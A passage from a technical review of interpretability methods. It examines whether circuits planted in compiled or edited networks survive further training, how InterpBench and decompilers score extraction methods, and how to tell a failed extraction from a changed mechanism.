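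A probe is itself a small trained model, so it may find signs of an ability in a network that never had it. A fair test therefore needs such a network for comparison. Jain and colleagues included one in a further experiment with 91-million-parameter language models trained on short children's stories. They used three methods to fine-tune the models to stop writing stories with a plot twist, and compared them with a model that had never seen such stories. Probes for twists remained more accurate on the fine-tuned models than on the comparison model, and at the lower learning rate the probes lost hardly any accuracy.

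The same comparison model shows how to read the relearning results. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, between 44% and 88% of the fine-tuned models' stories contained one, compared with 31% for the model that had never seen any. After 3,000 steps the figures were 75% to 94% and 81%, so most of the head start was gone. What counts as a revived ability thus depends on when the researcher stops and on what the comparison model can do by then. (Another language model judged whether a story had a twist, and it was right about 92% of the time.)

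Jain and colleagues used several tools because each has known weaknesses. For the compiled counter with the fixed difference, the attention maps, pruning and reverse fine-tuning agree, though only pruning directly supports a working counter underneath. For the compiled model that learned to count b's at 0.01, the evidence is leftover attention, activations in a new channel and fast relearning, which fit a partly dismantled counter just as well.

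It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond such settings. The compiled models have only one attention head per block and perform tiny tasks. A compiled model has no original learning rate to compare with, so Jain and colleagues called 0.1 "large" and 0.001 "small" by the usual standards for this kind of training. Elsewhere they limit their claims to fine-tuning at learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than the original. They cite Kotha and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues, who reached similar conclusions about fine-tuning in other settings. But their own compiled counter trained at 0.1 is a clear counterexample, and a benchmark that retrains its networks heavily would be closer to that case.

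### Scoring a method on the fine-tuned counter

Suppose the wrapper explanation is right, and a researcher applies an extraction method to the compiled model trained at 0.01 with the fixed difference in every string. The table shows three accounts the method might return if the difference is 1.

| Extracted account | Matches the planted program | Matches the network's answers with the fixed difference | Matches the network's answers without it |
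|---|---|---|---|
| "Counts a" | Yes | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| "Counts b" | No | 98.3% | 0.2% |
| "Counts a, then adds 1" | In part | Nearly always | Nearly always |

(The percentages in the first two rows are Jain and colleagues' measurements. The last row is what the wrapper explanation predicts.)

Scoring by recovery ranks "counts a" first, although that account correctly describes only the second block and gets almost every answer of the network wrong. Scoring by fidelity is no better if the researcher uses strings like those in the training data, because "counts b" then looks almost perfect even though the network barely attends to b's. That error shows up only on strings without the fixed difference.

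The verdict "not recovered" is just as ambiguous. A method that returns the third account gets this verdict because the planted program has no step that adds 1, yet the third account describes this network better than the planted program does. A method that finds no counter of a's in the model trained at 0.1 without the fixed difference also gets this verdict, but it is probably right, because training destroyed the counter. A poor method could get the same verdict on a compiled model that had no further training, where the counter is certainly present.

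A researcher would need two answer keys to score a method fairly on the fine-tuned counter, one for the second block and one for the whole network. The compiled program can serve only as the key for the second block, and only after someone has checked that the block still counts a's. The key for the whole network has to come from experiments on the fine-tuned network.

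## Compiled transformers retrained to keep their circuit

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned compiled transformers to see how training on a new task would affect an existing mechanism. Other researchers have retrained compiled transformers to make their weights look like the product of ordinary training while keeping the mechanism as the compiler wrote it. To do this, they add terms to the loss that penalise departures from the compiled model. Whether the compiled program is still ground truth afterwards depends on what those terms measure.

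### Compressing the residual stream

Ordinary networks seem to hold more features than they have dimensions by letting features share directions, which researchers call superposition. Compiled models keep every variable separate, so Lindner and colleagues forced the variables together with the single trained matrix of their compression experiment. This matrix, W, has size D × d, where D is the number of dimensions in the compiled model and d is a smaller number. Every layer reads from the smaller stream and writes to it through W. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over inputs x:

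loss(f(x), f̂(x)) + Σ_i (h_i(x) − ĥ_i(x))²

Here f(x) is the compiled model's answer, h_i(x) is the output of its layer i, and the hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong intermediate results. Lindner and colleagues gave the two terms equal weight and found that other weightings made little difference.

They tried this on two programs. The one that computes the fraction of x's so far worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with the compiled model's 14, but worse with fewer than 6. To see what W had preserved, they examined a version with 8 dimensions. The input letter x, the mark for "this is an x" and the running fraction mostly had separate directions. The position numbers shared directions, and the letters a, b and c had disappeared, because the task does not require telling them apart. A probe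 for the letter a should therefore fail on this model, even though the compiler's record lists a dimension for that letter.

In the other program, the number sorter, the layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's because training had re-encoded one variable. One variable can cause a gap that large, since a vector with three equal entries that loses one has a cosine similarity of √(2/3), or about 0.82, with the original. The second loss term penalised the discrepancy throughout 300,000 training steps without removing it, so penalising changes to intermediate results does not guarantee that they stay the same.

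Lindner and colleagues could have trained a separate matrix for each layer, or trained other weights as well. They point out that such choices involve a tradeoff between making the model realistic and enforcing the planted computation.

### Why untouched compiled weights are poor test objects

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways compiled transformers differ from trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, no features share directions, and the task uses only a small part of the available activations. Compression makes features share directions, but a component that is all zeros in the compiled model stays all zeros.

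A method can succeed at finding the circuit in a compiled transformer for the wrong reason. For example, one that listed every component with nonzero weights would do well, but in a trained transformer, where practically every weight is nonzero, it would return the whole network.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new transformer for each program, using the compiled one as a teacher, rather than adjusting the compiled weights. The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads have no compiled counterpart. They assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The result is InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. All but one come from RASP programs, 59 of them from TracrBench. The exception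 implements a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers proposed for completing a sentence with the right name.

### An interchange intervention by hand

Training on correct answers alone would not transfer the mechanism, so Gupta and colleagues also compare the two models under interchange interventions. An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces one component's activation with the value it has on another input, the source.

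Suppose a program reads three numbers p, q and r, adds p and q, and multiplies the sum by r. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the sum is 3 and the answer is 9. On the source input (4, 1, 2), the sum is 5 and the answer is 10. If the program runs on the base input but uses the sum from the source input, the answer is 5 × 3 = 15, which neither input gives by itself.

Suppose a network has a component M meant to hold the sum and a component U meant to do nothing. The table shows three networks that answer correctly on every input.

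| Network | M holds | U holds | Final step | No swap | M swapped | U swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p + q | nothing | M × r | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| B | p + q | r | M × U | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| C | p × r | q × r | M + U | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Correct result | | | | 9 | 15 | 9 |

Network C answers correctly without ever computing p + q, and swapping M shows this. Network B passes that test because M holds the sum, but the network relies on U to carry r, which only swapping U shows.

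The three columns of results correspond to the three losses in Gupta and colleagues' method, strict interchange intervention training:

- The behaviour loss compares the new model's ordinary answer with the correct one.
- The interchange loss picks a variable in the compiled model, swaps it there, swaps the assigned component in the new model, and compares the two answers.
- The strictness loss swaps a component that has no assigned variable and penalises any change from the correct answer for the base input.

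Geiger and colleagues introduced the first two losses as interchange intervention training. That method never intervenes on unassigned components, so it allows networks like B. Gupta and colleagues added the third loss to address this. When they trained models without the third loss, components outside the circuit often had large effects on the output.

### Did the circuit stay in place?

Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based models closely. They trained each until it passed every swap test on held-out inputs, both for components in the circuit and for those outside it. They then measured how often swapping a single component changed the output. For most of the models, swapping a circuit component always did. Swapping a component outside the circuit almost never did, and the highest rate was 9%.

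Natural circuits are far less distinct from the rest of their network. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that components in the accepted circuit for the name task had an average effect of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

They also tried setting a component to zero or to its average value, two interventions not used in training. The table shows five of the 16 models.

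| Task | Largest effect of swapping one outside component | Largest effect of zeroing one outside component | Accuracy with all outside components at their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Return the input unchanged | 1% | 0% | 63% |
| Detect spam keywords | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 0% | 0% | 100% |

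The effects of zeroing are compatible with an intact circuit. A component outside the circuit may add the same constant to the output for every input. Swapping that constant for an identical one changes nothing, so the strictness loss does not penalize it, but zeroing removes the constant and can make the answer wrong. The outputs of most outside components with large effects did vary very little. Gupta and colleagues could not explain the few exceptions they found, and they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

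The last column is harder to dismiss, because setting a component with a constant output to its average should change nothing. Yet accuracy fell in 14 of the 16 models and stayed above 90% in only seven. Some outside components must vary enough to affect accuracy together, even though each has almost no effect by itself. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to activations that never occur in normal use and to the strict requirement that numerical answers be within 0.05 of the correct value. But the model that computes the fraction of x's made large errors for a number between 0 and 1, with only 29% of its answers within 0.1 and 84% within 0.25.

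This is a problem for faithfulness scores, which depend on how well the network works when everything outside a proposed circuit is switched off. If switching parts off means setting them to their average values, the correct circuit for the fraction of x's would score zero. A method that searches for circuits with high faithfulness scores would then reject the correct circuit.

Gupta and colleagues later partly addressed the problem by changing the training. For 69 further models, they gave each outside component a 50% chance of being swapped in a given step, and swapped all the chosen ones together. Swapping only one at a time allows what they call backup behaviour, in which other outside components compensate for the one that training has disturbed.

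The answer key can also include unnecessary components. In the model that returns its input unchanged, swapping at least one circuit component had no measurable effect. A method that omits such a component would lose points, even though the network's answers do not seem to depend on it.

### How natural the weights are

To measure realism, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks using only the correct answers. They then compared the models' weight distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. On the fraction-of-x's task, the divergence from the ordinary model was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the strictly trained one.

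This is a large improvement, but it concerns only how often each size of weight occurs. Shuffling all the weights would destroy the network without changing that distribution. For a comparison that depends more on structure, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, a circuit discovery method, on all three kinds of model, disabled the components it rejected, and recorded the accuracy at different settings. Across five tasks, the results for strictly trained models had a correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. Models trained without the strictness loss reached 0.86. The constraint that protects the circuit might therefore make the models somewhat less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a claim.

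The strictly trained models also had unusually small gradients, possibly because training had continued until they passed every test. Many circuit discovery methods rely on gradients, so their scores may partly reflect how the benchmark was made.

### How circuit discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods. ACDC works backwards through the network and tests each connection by intervening on it. Subnetwork probing learns which parts can be masked without harming the result, and has one version that masks components and another that masks connections. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of intervening on each connection. The fifth method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, makes that estimate more reliable by averaging gradients over several intermediate points.

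Each method ranks the connections, and its score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. An effect size of 0.5 would mean that neither method tends to score higher.

| Method compared with ACDC | Effect size in ACDC's favour | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
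| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The first two differences are clear. Testing against known circuits separated ACDC from subnetwork probing, which earlier comparisons, mostly using circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not done. The last two rows are much less decisive. Gupta and colleagues count ACDC as better than the connection version of subnetwork probing but not better than integrated gradients, even though the effect is slightly larger in the comparison with integrated gradients.

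ACDC also generally found circuits in compiled models at least as easily as in the strictly trained ones. This supports the original complaint that compiled models without further training are too easy a test.

### What the guarantee covers

Passing the swap tests is good evidence that a particular component carries a particular variable, but it doesn't validate every detail of the compiled program. The training constrains each attention head as a whole and leaves its parts free, so a trained head may divide the work of choosing where to read and what to copy differently from the compiled one. Gupta and colleagues therefore score methods by whole heads. An extraction method could describe the inside of a head differently from the RASP program and still be right.

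The guarantee also depends on the inputs. Gupta and colleagues drew between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs for each task and note that components outside the circuit may not stay constant on other kinds of input.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to the weights that Gupta and colleagues released. The losses held the circuit in place during training, but nothing in the finished network keeps it there. If someone fine-tuned network A from the earlier table on a new task with an ordinary loss, that loss would reward correct answers and would not distinguish A from a network like B or C. They would then have to test again whether the circuit was still there, as with the compiled counter that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned. The obvious way would be to repeat the swap tests, since the compiled model is still available for comparison.

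### Later uses and criticisms

Strict training does not reliably succeed on new programs. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied it to 30 further candidates from TracrBench and kept only the eight that passed their reconstruction check. They wanted more models with known circuits to train a system that learns which connections belong to a circuit, then predicts the circuits of unseen models. Its median score on 16 held-out cases was 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

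A high score of this kind is ambiguous. Strict training makes the components outside a circuit unusually inactive, so a system trained on these labels could learn to detect that inactivity rather than features that would identify a circuit in an ordinary network. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with planted circuits. They say they used InterpBench because no established method provides unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

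*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports the errors of three methods on 16 InterpBench cases. Between 72% and 81% of the errors were connections in the answer key that the method missed. Some of these might be connections the network barely uses, like the idle component in the model that returns its input. But in three cases one method missed connections that another found, so at least those misses look like real failures.

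*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) extends the answer key from where a circuit is to what its parts do. The researchers labelled 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits by tracing each one back to its variable in the RASP program. AI agents then examined the components, proposed explanations and tested them by intervention. The best agent chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of components. The labels are reasonable as long as they name the variable that a component carries, because that is what the swap tests check. A label that also described how the component computes the variable would go beyond the evidence.

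Khan and colleagues also tested how well success on planted circuits transfers to an ordinary language model. They ran three agents on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, and had people judge the explanations. The agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, by a narrow margin. On the Llama circuit, it got one of ten components right and seven wrong, while the agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right. The test covers only one circuit, and its reference answers are a human interpretation, but a reversal this large is a reason not to rank methods by InterpBench alone.

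*MIB* (2025), a benchmark that covers larger language models, describes the InterpBench tasks as "relatively simple, as the circuits are hand-crafted". Gupta and colleagues concede that their models are very small and perform only one task each. They still regard InterpBench as a minimum test, and argue that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on the largest models. That inference is too strong for methods that use gradients. Such a method might fail on InterpBench because the gradients are unusually small, and work better on a network with larger ones.

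### Decompiling weights that nobody retrained

If a compiled model is not retrained, its source program describes its mechanism exactly, and reading the weights is much easier. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. This second transformer reads each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece.

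They tested this decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it predicted each piece of code given the correct program up to that point. In the other, it continued from its own output, as it would in practice.

| Result | Given the correct code so far | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | about 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without error | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the original program | 41% | 73% |

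Thurnherr and Riesen's headline figures, over 30% identical programs and over 70% equivalent ones, come from different tests. When the decompiler writes freely, it recovers the exact program about a quarter of the time and produces a different program with the same behaviour nearly half the time.

Some of those differences are harmless. In one example, the original takes the absolute value of a count and the decompiled program replaces negative counts with zero, which has the same effect because counts are never negative. Different programs can also compile to identical weights, in which case both are correct. But equivalent behaviour is a weak test of whether the decompiler found the mechanism. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had identical code.

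The score also doesn't measure how well the decompiler would work on trained weights. The decompiler was trained to reverse one compiler, which produces sparse, regularly structured matrices, and Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that gradient descent produces dense, unstructured ones. Their decompiler is also about a thousand times larger than the transformers it decompiles.

They suggest training the decompiler on compressed Tracr models as a step towards realistic weights. But the label for each training example would presumably still be the program given to the compiler. For a model like the compressed sorter, that program misdescribes how the network stores one of its variables, so the decompiler would learn the same mistake.

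## Algorithms written into pre-trained language models

A compiled transformer initially contains only the planted program. A pre-trained language model may already have its own way of doing the task, or be able to build one quickly from what it has learned. If someone plants a mechanism in such a model, called the host, and it then answers correctly, either the planted mechanism or the host's own could be responsible.

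### Fine-tuning GPT-2 to hold a program's variables

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) planted three programs in GPT-2-large. One counts the x's in a string of x's and y's, and another adds two numbers of up to three digits. The third checks whether brackets are balanced but treats each kind of bracket separately, so it accepts "[(])".

They compiled each program with Tracr and then fine-tuned GPT-2 to minimise the sum of three losses:

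- The task loss is the ordinary error on the answers.
- The algorithm loss is the average of 1 − cos(M·h_i, c_i) over the compiled model's layers. Here c_i is the compiled model's residual stream after layer i, h_i is GPT-2's, and M is a linear map into the smaller compiled space, trained at the same time. The loss is zero if the two always point in the same direction.
- The KL loss penalises GPT-2 for predicting different next words from the original model on ordinary web text.

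The compiler records what each dimension of c_i stands for, so a researcher can use M to read the program's variables out of GPT-2. In an example printed in the paper, with "[(])", the decoded number of open round brackets correctly rises to 1 at "(" and returns to 0 at ")", but the decoded position of the last token is 16 instead of 14. Vergara-Browne and Soto don't report how often the decoded values are right across the test set.

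M is just a linear probe, so GPT-2 could encode the variables without using them. Vergara-Browne and Soto therefore also altered the residual stream during training. After the last layer that the algorithm loss covers, they kept the part of the stream that M can read and replaced the rest with that of another example. This amounts to an interchange intervention on everything except the planted variables. GPT-2 could then answer reliably only if the part they kept contained what the later layers needed.

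Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 solved almost none of the test problems. Afterwards it solved 99.9% of the bracket problems, 99.2% of the counting problems and 95.0% of the additions, and it predicted unrelated text about as well as before. But a GPT-2 trained with only the task loss and the KL loss did slightly better on all three tasks. Gradient descent can thus find a solution without the planted program, and a network could use that solution instead of the program.

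### Whether GPT-2 uses the variables

To test this, Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the residual stream in the directions that encode the answer, and compared the damage with the effect of adding noise in the same number of random directions. They show the result for the bracket task, where noise in the answer's directions did more harm at every strength. They call this partial evidence.

The test covers only the program's final answer, which the program computes by counting the opening and closing brackets of each kind and comparing the counts. GPT-2 could find the answer another way, write it in the expected directions, and fill in the counts only because the algorithm loss rewards them. Noise in the answer's directions would still do damage in that case. The swap during training would not stop GPT-2 from bypassing the counts, because the answer is among the variables it leaves in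 place. Changing an intermediate count would test more directly whether GPT-2 uses the counts. If GPT-2 processes "[(])" with the round-bracket count taken from "[(]", where one round bracket is still open, its answer should switch from yes to no.

Tests on unfamiliar inputs give more reason for doubt. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Can the compiled program solve it? | GPT-2 with the planted program | GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning |
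|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets with the last one removed | Yes | 96.6 | 75.3 |
| A fourth kind of bracket | No | 99.1 | 84.3 |
| Counting x's with no y's present | Yes | 21.9 | 33.3 |
| Counting x's with every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Sums that carry through every digit, such as 299 + 1 | Yes | 47.8 | 49.1 |

The compiled program only counts x's, so replacing y with z makes no difference to it, but GPT-2 then gets more than 95% of the strings wrong. The program therefore can't correctly describe what GPT-2 does with those strings. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that GPT-2 does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs far from its training data.

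The bracket results are much better, but not all of them are evidence that GPT-2 uses the planted program. The program has no variable for a fourth kind of bracket, yet GPT-2 was still right 99.1% of the time when one was included. Either GPT-2 had learned something more general than the program, or the familiar brackets were usually enough to determine the answer.

Vergara-Browne and Soto did not train the models further after planting the programs, so their results don't show whether the variables would last without the algorithm loss and the swap.

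### A network written from nothing

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of small networks in a single reply, without training them or running any code. They called this weight-space programming. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments, including one in which Astra wrote networks with 20,486 weights to play a miniature version of Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The new networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with the 517 reported by the MIT researchers.

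Goworek and colleagues then asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, to translate Astra's Breakout network into Python. The models worked separately, each with the weights, the architecture and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were instructed not to run the network or simulate the game. Both resulting programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also concluded that two units detect the ball's direction of travel, four others compute where it will come down, and the second layer moves the paddle to that spot.

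This reading matches the design Astra described when it wrote the network, so recovery and fidelity coincide here, as they should in a network that nobody has trained further. The two models also decompiled much weaker networks, including one by Claude Opus 4.5 that scored 1, and reproduced their mistakes exactly, which a program that just played Breakout well would not have done.

The network was easy to read, though, because only about 4% of its weights are nonzero, and weights of 200 to 1,000 make its decision units behave like switches. Every weight also started at zero, so the written algorithm had no host mechanism to compete with. Goworek and colleagues don't report training the written networks further. Reading ordinarily trained networks went less well. Given the weights of a network that plays Whac-A-Mole, Astra worked out where the nine holes were but not which action whacks a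 mole, although it had no tools for that test.

### Checking a later edit against an earlier one

In *WeightCode* (2026), Li, Cui and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 add capabilities to networks that already worked. These were small image classifiers, command-following models and a game-playing network, not language models, but the experiments show directly how a later edit can affect an earlier one.

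Opus writes a program that measures the network and calculates new weights without gradient descent. One such program makes an image classifier more resistant to noise. In each of three blocks, it turns two MLP units that do almost nothing on clean images into a gate. When noise shifts the network's activations in a particular direction, the gate opens and subtracts the shift. Li and colleagues tested this mechanism by removing gates. The program had improved accuracy by 31.75 percentage points, the sum of the gain on noisy images and the small change on clean ones. Removing one gate cut this improvement to 10.05 points, and removing all three returned the classifier to its original accuracy.

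They then had Opus write a second program, for images with low contrast, and checked it against the first:

1. Opus receives the edited network, the first program's code and labelled examples of the new kind of image.
2. It can submit up to eight candidates. For each one, the check counts how many of 4,000 images the candidate fixes minus how many it breaks, separately for the new condition and for every earlier one.
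3. A candidate qualifies only if no earlier capability loses more than 20 images on balance, or 0.5%.
4. The qualifying candidate with the best total wins. If none qualifies, the network stays as it was.

Li and colleagues ran this six times, and accuracy on noisy test images never changed by more than 0.23 points. This check covers only behaviour, and an edit that caused errors on 500 noisy images and corrected 490 others would pass. But they also checked the weights, and none of the six programs had changed the two units of the first gate or the blocks that contain the other two. The planted weights were therefore intact, although edits elsewhere can still change the signals that reach them.

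Li and colleagues applied a contrast program written for the original network to the edited one, where it did much worse. The program searched for units that are idle on clean images, found the two that now held the noise gate, and overwrote them. This made the network fail on 1,224 of 4,000 noisy images, and losing those two units accounted for 81% of the damage. A researcher who removed the gate and tested the network only on clean images would likewise conclude that nothing depended on it.

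In one control experiment, Li and colleagues trained a written mechanism further. They trained only the 3,846 weights that the noise program had changed and froze the rest. Starting from the program's values, training raised the improvement from 31.75 to 33.35 points. Starting from the original values, the same training gained only 3.60 points. The written values were clearly a good starting point, but the experiment does not show that the gates survived, because Li and colleagues report only accuracy. Freezing the other weights also prevented any other part of the network from taking over, and choosing the best of several training runs would have excluded any run that ruined the result.

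The host network's own mechanism sometimes interfered with the added one and sometimes performed most of the computation. One network had learned to walk to a named object, and Opus wrote in the ability to pick objects up. This edit needed an extra detector to stop the network from pressing forward when an object blocked its path. Another network turned short commands into sequences of actions, and Opus taught it the verb "jump" by changing 257 weights. The edit gave "jump" the average of the internal codes for "walk", "look" and "run" and added an output for the new action. Accuracy on commands that combine "jump" with other words rose from 0% to 99.8%. All the layers between input and output are still the host's, so the record of the edit covers only a small part of how the network computes its answer.

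### Modules with their own switch

Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) applied this approach to language models in *Don't Train It, Write It*. A coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 added attention heads and MLP neurons to the existing layers of small models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. The agent wrote modules for adding numbers of up to 30 digits, multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits, and solving several kinds of puzzle from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as tracking objects that people swap. A gate multiplies the output of nearly every added group of heads or neurons, and is exactly zero unless the prompt resembles the module's task.

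Most of the verification tested behaviour. Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test problems and success criteria before the first official session, and the agent never saw those problems. All ten addition modules answered every test problem correctly. The multiplication modules averaged 100.0% on numbers too long for the host models to multiply, although the agent could try the modules only on numbers of up to six digits. With five modules installed together, Qwen made identical predictions to the unmodified model on about a million tokens of unrelated text. Four of 45 multiplication and puzzle modules had measurable side effects when tested individually.

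A perfect test score does not show that an addition module adds correctly for all inputs, because each module uses only a limited number of columns to work out a carry. In 444,444,445 + 555,555,555, the carry from the last column must pass through eight columns whose digits sum to 9, and a run of five to eight such columns can make a module fail. Random digits sum to 9 in about one column in ten, so a test of 3,000 random sums, 100 for each length, contains on average about 0.3 runs of five or more. An extraction method that reported the limit on columns would describe the module better than the label "addition" does.

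There is less evidence from inside the modules. A separate audit traced their weights to the code that calculated them, and the agent's reports describe what the weights are meant to do. Rivadeneira Quintero leaves reading the circuits back and comparing them with those descriptions for future work.

In 54 of 55 official sessions, the agent left the host's original weights unchanged. The host therefore still computes its own answer while a module is on, and the module has to outweigh it. How much the two compete depends on the task. Unmodified Qwen already evaluated 78% of true-or-false expressions correctly, so a correct answer on that task is weak evidence that the module produced it. Qwen almost never multiplied long numbers correctly. On puzzles about who is lying, it did little better than chance when it answered immediately but got up to 84% right when it wrote out its reasoning, so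 it has its own method, which the module bypasses.

Planted modules can also interfere with each other. In Gemma, the agent could not combine its multiplication modules with the object-tracking modules, because one set or the other began to give different answers.

The wording of a prompt can affect which mechanism determines the answer. When navigation puzzles were reworded, the accuracy of Gemma with its modules fell from 100% to 78%. On the reworded puzzles that involve turns, its accuracy was 57.7%, about the same as unmodified Gemma's 57.8% on navigation puzzles with the original wording. The module may have failed to switch on, so that the host model produced the answer, or it may have switched on and parsed the instructions incorrectly. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

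The evaluator tested the modules exactly as the agent had written them, so their scores are no evidence that the modules would survive fine-tuning. While a gate is firmly at zero, its module receives no gradient, so training on unrelated text would not change the module's weights, apart from any weight decay. But the modules read the host's activations, which training changes, so a module could stop working even if its own weights stayed the same. A researcher who compared only those weights with the original record would wrongly conclude that the mechanism was intact.

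Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, compiled a small story-writing network into 40 new layers in front of Qwen3.5-0.8B. They avoided competition from the host model with a flag that makes its own layers add nothing while the combined model writes a story. In the runs they tested, the combined model's output matched that of the story-writing network character for character. This shows which mechanism writes the story, but the story-writing network learned its task by gradient descent, so its 5.7 million nonzero weights record the calculation exactly without explaining how it produces a story.

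The exact match also depends on every intermediate value being a whole number small enough for the host's number format. Ordinary gradient descent would turn the whole-number weights into fractions, so the guarantee would no longer hold after the first update, even if the stories stayed the same for a while.

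## How to tell a failed extraction from a changed mechanism

If an extraction method returns something other than the planted mechanism after further training, there are at least four possible explanations. The method may have missed a mechanism that is still there, as when a badly chosen grid merges two states of an inserted automaton. Training may have changed the mechanism, in which case the new result is correct. The mechanism may be intact but no longer determine the answer by itself, either because the network has stopped using it, as may have happened with the conformation patterns in the DNA network, or because training has added a second mechanism. Or several descriptions may fit the network equally well, and the method may have returned a different one from the one planted.

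Telling these apart usually takes more than one experiment, because each can mislead in its own way.

### Six tests

1. Run the extraction method on the planted network before any further training.
2. Run it again at checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.
3. Give the network inputs on which the planted mechanism and the suspected new one disagree.
4. Ablate the planted components.
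5. Intervene on the planted variables by swapping in their values from other inputs.
6. Train a control network on the same data from random starting weights, and run the same extraction method on it.

The table shows what each test should find if it works perfectly.

| Test | Method failed | Mechanism changed | Mechanism idle | Second mechanism added | Several descriptions fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
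| Extraction before training | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | May already return another description |
| Extraction at checkpoints | Fails while swaps still work | Changes when swaps stop working | Changes when ablation stops mattering | Gains a part | May alternate between descriptions |
| Inputs that separate the mechanisms | Answers follow the planted one | Answers follow the new one | Answers follow the new one | Answers follow either, or a mixture | May not exist |
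| Ablation | Answers break | Effects differ from the plan | No effect | Weak effect | Answers break |
| Swaps | Answers change as planned | Answers do not change as planned | No effect | Answers change in some cases | Answers change as planned |
| Control network | Works differently | Works much the same | Lacks only the idle parts | Lacks a working part | May yield any of the descriptions |

The first and easiest test is to run the extraction method on the network before further training. If the method fails there, a changed mechanism can't be the reason. Success rules out much less, because compiled weights are mostly zeros and the method may rely on that, so it could fail after training even if the mechanism is intact.

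Rotating the residual stream is another partial check on the extraction method. In a transformer without normalisation layers, a researcher can multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse rotation. The two cancel out, so each head and neuron computes exactly what it did before, but few of the weights that were zero are still zero. If a method recovers the mechanism before the rotation and misses it afterwards, the method is at fault.

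### Decompiling ordinarily trained transformers

Without a planted mechanism, it is much harder to say who is to blame for a failure. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs from small transformers that had learned their tasks by ordinary training. Their method has three stages:

1. It rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP, with one variable for each path that information can take through the network. Most variables refer directly to tokens or positions. The translation is exact only if a fixed scaling can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers at each position according to their spread.
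2. It prunes the program by training switches that turn off as many parts as possible while keeping the output close to the network's.
3. Where it can, it replaces the remaining matrices and functions with ready-made operations such as "attend to the previous position".

Pruning matters because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, pruning reduces the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. Those three lines average the characters seen so far, use each character's share as its score, and choose the character with the highest score.

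Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program agrees with the network at every position where training scored the network's predictions. The networks were trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, but the comparison includes strings of up to 150. This criterion measures fidelity to the network. The pruning stage also uses the network's own outputs as its target, whereas MofN's retraining probably used the correct labels.

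The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which some network had learned to handle longer strings, and failed on the three for which none had. Among the formal languages, it succeeded on nine of the 14 whose networks handled longer strings and on none of the three whose networks did not. Huang and colleagues regard the failures on networks that couldn't handle longer strings as a finding about those networks, which probably have no short program to extract.

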